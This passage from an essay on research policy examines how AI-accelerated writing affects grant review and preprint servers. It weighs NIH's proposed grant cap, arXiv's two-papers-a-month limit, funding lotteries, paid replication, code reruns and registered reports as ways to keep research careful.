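Meanwhile, reviewers are looking at each application less closely. NIH panels normally discuss about half of the applications but now discuss 30% to 35%. Applications in the middle third can still win money, but the panel doesn't discuss them. Three reviewers still write a critique of every application, but most applicants lose the discussion in which one reviewer might notice what another missed. NIH introduced the change to clear a backlog from the 2025 government shutdown, then kept it because of the volume of applications.

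In June 2026, NIH's *Request for Information* (2026) proposed capping the number of research project grants that one person can lead at the same time, with options of two, three or four. UCSF's *NIH Seeks Input on Proposed Cap for Research Project Grants per Investigator* (2026) reports NIH's estimate that the cap would free between $1.3 billion and $3.5 billion for another 1,900 to 5,200 investigators, or roughly $680,000 each. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, the highest scorer of ten labs passes on its habits. A cap addresses this problem more directly, because a lab at the limit gains no further grants from publishing more.

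NIH received nearly 3,300 comments, and its *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026) reports that 40% opposed the cap, 32% had mixed views and 27% supported it. Commenters were self-selected, so these aren't survey results. In the most damaging objection, people on every side expected investigators to hand the formal title to a colleague while still running the work. Opponents also doubted that the number of grants is a good measure of a lab's size, and about 750 comments suggested capping dollars instead. But a third of the opponents preferred a limit of four grants, so some of the disagreement was over where to set the cap.

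### arXiv's two papers a month

arXiv's cap, which began on 1 October 2026, allows each person two new submissions per calendar month and three under consideration at any time. Moderators could already slow down individual authors at their own discretion. arXiv had also tightened its rules on who could post what. According to Gault (2026), it stopped accepting most review and position papers in computer science in late 2025, and since January it has required new authors to get an endorsement from an established one.

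The laboratory example shows how a cap on papers could encourage checking. With AI, the lab can produce 20 unchecked papers a year or 10 checked ones. If it can post only 10, skipping the check saves 500 hours but adds no papers, so even a small penalty makes checking worthwhile unless the lab has a better use for the time. But arXiv's limit works out at 24 papers a year, more than this lab could produce even without checking. Co-authors can also take turns as the submitter, so a lab with four members would be allowed 96. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do this.

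Only one month of data on the cap exists. Times Higher Education figures show that submissions were 4% higher in October than in September, which had the same number of weekdays. Growth of 40% a year would produce a rise of about 3% a month, so the cap had no visible effect. However, October is often busier than September on arXiv, so the cap may have prevented a larger rise.

Avasthi (2026) makes the fullest case against the cap. She argues that AI removed the natural limit on how fast people could write papers and that arXiv has imposed a new one to suit its volunteer moderators, so their time now determines how much science enters the record each month. Researchers who can get from a question to a result in days will reach the cap soonest, and she thinks they are often the people one would most want to share their work openly.

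Avasthi also thinks the cap restricts the wrong people. Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames a relatively small proportion of authors for submitting many low-quality papers, which can delay everyone else's submissions by days or weeks. Avasthi replies that arXiv should act against those authors. A paper mill can get around the cap by rotating its submitters, while a lab that finishes three papers after two years of work has to wait, as does a student posting thesis chapters. A rejected paper still uses up a slot, so an author with an unusual paper may decide not to submit it.

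arXiv's answer is that the cap is temporary. Boboris calls it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what good practice looks like for authors who use AI. Avasthi points out that the announcement gives no criteria for lifting it. Some relief was clearly necessary, though. arXiv has about 300 volunteer moderators, according to Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, which means about 135 submissions each in September. Cutts adds that several journals and conferences have adopted similar limits, and that OSF Preprints, a general preprint server, stopped taking submissions altogether in August 2025. She also questions whether slower publication slows science at all, since publishing more isn't the same as learning more.

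I think Avasthi is right that a cap is a blunt way to encourage checking, because a careful paper and a careless one each take up one slot. She would rather let papers through quickly if they link their claims to raw data, code and version histories, and hold papers that offer no such evidence for a closer look. That would reward authors for making their work checkable, but it depends on tools that arXiv hasn't built and on fake records being harder to produce than fake papers. She believes they are, at least in bulk, but nobody has tested this against the newest agents.

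### Lotteries above a quality bar

Many funding reformers would leave part of the decision to chance. In *Research Funding*, Fang and Casadevall (2016) proposed a lottery among the applications that reviewers judge worth funding. They argued mainly that panels can't reliably rank the best proposals, so ranking them lets in bias without adding much information. A lottery would at least make explicit the role that chance already plays.

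A lottery could also save time. In a contest, every extra hour of polishing slightly improves an applicant's chances, but in a lottery it stops helping once the application clears the bar. Gross and Bergstrom found that a partial lottery can restore the efficiency that a competition loses as awards become scarcer, although the average funded project is then somewhat less valuable. They knew of no real-world comparison, but they reported that when two NSF divisions moved to a shorter first-round application, partly to cut researchers' workload, the total workload hardly changed. NSF dropped the scheme.

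AI creates a problem for lotteries that older plans for them didn't have to address. Suppose a funder makes 300 awards by lottery among 1,000 eligible researchers with one proposal each, so everyone has a 30% chance. A researcher who uses AI to enter three qualifying proposals raises their chance of winning at least one award to about 66%. If everyone does the same, the chance falls to about 27%, and reviewers have three times as much to read. A lottery therefore needs a limit on entries, probably a strict one.

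In *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) added funding to the 2016 model to test whether a lottery would make research more careful. Each study uses one unit of funding. At every step, ten random labs apply for a grant that pays for 10 to 85 studies, and one wins. New labs still copy the habits of the labs that publish most, but careful labs now work as fast as careless ones.

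When the funder chose the lab with the most papers, false findings came to dominate the literature. Choosing at random slowed this but did not prevent it, because hiring still favoured the labs that published most and a random draw did nothing to counter that. False findings stayed rare only when the funder chose the labs with the lowest false-positive rates. Even that could fail if grants were very large, because a lab that was lucky early on could then publish for years without winning another.

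The encouraging result came from a lottery that excluded only labs with a false-positive rate of 30% or more, six times the usual standard. In many of the runs, this cut the share of false findings by about 60% compared with a pure lottery.

This seems to depend a good deal on journals. Let p be the share of negative results that journals publish and r the share of wrong results that reviewers stop. Under the model's rules, with one hypothesis in ten true as before, a lab with a false-positive rate of α publishes on average

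0.08 + 0.02p(1 − r) + 0.9[p + α(1 − p − r)]

papers per study. As long as p + r is less than 1, a higher α means more papers, so selection favours careless labs. This fits the simulations, in which publishing negative results helped only if journals published nearly all of them, and better peer review helped only if it was nearly perfect, but the two together worked at lower levels.

The table shows the share of published findings that are wrong, calculated from the same rules rather than simulated. The calculation assumes that labs drift until they are as careless as the funder allows.

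| Negative results published, and wrong results stopped | Pure lottery | Lottery that excludes labs above 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% of each | 92% | 77% |
| 20% of each | 90% | 52% |
| 40% of each | 87% | 33% |

The lenient bar does little on its own and a lot when journals improve as well.

A weakness of the model is that its funder knows each lab's false-positive rate, which real funders don't. Smaldino and colleagues accept that rigour is hard and time-consuming for reviewers to judge, and that people will game any automatic measure. They suggest looking for open data and code, analysis plans registered in advance, and hypotheses with a strong basis in theory. Theory matters because a field that tests more plausible ideas gets fewer false positives from the same methods. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, found that science can improve under pressure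 to publish if labs can put effort into choosing better hypotheses. But a chatbot can produce a tidy folder of code and a theoretical justification for almost anything, so some of these signals are less reliable than they were in 2019.

Funders that have tried lotteries have mostly measured fairness. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) cites a 2023 British Academy announcement that the first year of its trial had brought a wider mix of winners and institutions. The paper also cites a 2020 survey by Liu, Choy and colleagues of applicants to a New Zealand health research fund that draws lots. Most respondents found the lottery acceptable for that scheme, but most also said it hadn't changed how long they spent on their application. This suggests that lotteries may not save applicants as much time as hoped, though these applicants still had to qualify for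 the draw, and only some of them answered the survey. Nobody seems to have studied whether lottery winners go on to do more reliable work.

### Judging people and funding institutions

If proposals no longer reveal much, funders could look at the applicants. Rees and Wilsdon, whose *Nature* article RoRI summarises, advise against banning AI in applications because a ban would probably be unenforceable. They suggest that funders use AI themselves to profile each applicant from several angles and to shortlist people whose record fits the claims in their proposal. They also suggest software that looks for novelty and likely impact.

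Checking claims against a record is a kind of verification that proposals seldom get now. But if an applicant's profile mostly reflects the number of papers and citations, judging applicants by it comes close to the worst funding rule in Smaldino and colleagues' model. The profile would also count fabricated references that credit prominent researchers with work they never wrote. A funder could avoid much of this by examining one or two of an applicant's papers properly, for example by having someone rerun the code of a paper picked at random. Applicants who didn't know which paper the funder would pick would have a reason to check all of them.

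Rees and Wilsdon themselves worry about concentrating money on people who have already succeeded. They think early-career researchers, under-represented groups, less prestigious institutions and new fields are likely to lose out, and they want funders to be open about how their systems work. The average age at which researchers first lead a major NIH grant rose from 38 in 1995 to 42 in 2025, according to *NIH Awards Record 1,648 Early-Career Investigator Grants, Launches Generation Discovery* (2026). NIH has tried to counter this trend, funding 1,648 such newcomers in 2026, a quarter more than its ten-year average. A panel that relied on track records would find it harder to fund newcomers, because they have little record to judge.

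Interviews are fairer to newcomers and harder to hand over to a chatbot, and they let a panel ask how the applicant knows that an earlier result is right. But interviewing each of the 7,710 applicants for the latest ERC Starting Grants for half an hour would take more than 3,800 hours, with several panel members present each time. Funders therefore interview only a shortlist, which they have to draw up from written applications.

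Funding institutions directly would remove the contest for each project. The NIH programme Generation Discovery, a small example, will recruit 100 early-career scientists over three years into the agency's own laboratories, where they won't depend on a series of outside grants. Gross and Bergstrom make a related suggestion, to reward good science once it is complete instead of promising proposals. The effort people put into winning would then go into research.

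Universities with block grants still hire and promote people largely on their publications, as the promotion policies in 121 countries show, so the pressure may only move from the funder to the department. There is little evidence on this, because Fanelli and colleagues' comparison of countries covered retractions and corrections, not ordinary checking. Block grants also tend to go to universities that are already strong, and they give a good researcher at a poorly funded university less of a chance than an open competition would.

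### Paying for replication and reruns

Researchers skip checks partly because checking earns them nothing, so funders and journals could pay for it. In October 2026, NIH said it would set up its first office for metascience, the study of how research works, and a programme called R3PEATS to support research, partnerships, infrastructure and training on rigour and reproducibility. Both are too new to have results.

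Modeling results on replication are mixed. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, rival labs replicated one another's work for credit, and effort still collapsed. Specialists paid to replicate don't need to win the competition for publications, but they can cover very little. Hill and Stein estimate that redoing a protein structure costs about $120,000. At that price, $10 million would pay for about 80 replications, so any particular paper is very unlikely to be checked and authors have little to fear. The money would do more good if funders spent it on the few results that many others rely on, where finding one error can save a great deal of wasted work.

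Rerunning an author's code takes far less time, so a journal could do it for every paper. The American Economic Association's journals employ a data editor whose team does this before publication. The laboratory example roughly illustrates the effect on authors. Suppose one unchecked paper in five has an error that a rerun would expose, and the journal rejects those papers. Authors then do better by checking their own work if the check takes less than a quarter of the production time. That limit is 50 hours when a paper takes 200 hours to produce, but 12.5 hours when AI has cut production to 50. If the journal instead lets authors fix the error and resubmit, they lose time but keep the paper, and their incentive to check no longer weakens as production speeds up.

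Requiring authors only to share their files does less. Smaldino and colleagues note that readers can't always use the data and code that journals make authors deposit. Coding agents should make reruns much less laborious, as long as staff ask them neutral questions. Most of the claims that Brodeur et al. tested were reproducible, but all the journals required data and code, so the result doesn't show how much the requirement contributed. A rerun also can't reveal that an author chose an analysis because it gave the best result.

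### Accepting studies before the results are known

Registered reports deal with that problem. A journal reviews the plan before the researchers do the study and promises to publish whatever they find, as long as they follow the plan. The researchers then gain nothing by trying many outcomes and keeping the best one. Registered reports also remove a penalty for honesty. In the laboratory example, a careful lab loses a paper whenever its checks show that a result is wrong, but with a registered report it corrects the result and still has its paper.

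Smaldino and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis by Allen and Mehler, who found far more negative results in registered reports than in the general literature. In a 2021 comparison of psychology papers, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens found that 96% of ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports. The gap may overstate the effect of the format, though, because researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they doubt, including replications of results they suspect are false.

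More negative results don't prove that authors check their work better. An author can follow an approved plan and still make a coding mistake. When publication is guaranteed, authors have less to lose from a dull result, but no more reason to look for errors. Registered reports also suit some researchers badly, because reviewers assess the plan before any data are collected, and a postdoc with a year left on a contract may not be able to wait.

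The most serious difficulty for AI-assisted work is that the author may know the result before submitting a plan. When data are public, as with the American health survey used in so many formulaic papers, an agent can run every analysis in an afternoon, and the author can then submit the most successful one as a plan. Editors would see a sensible proposal and a matching result. A journal could prevent this by accepting plans only for data that don't exist yet or that nobody outside the survey has seen, such as its next release.
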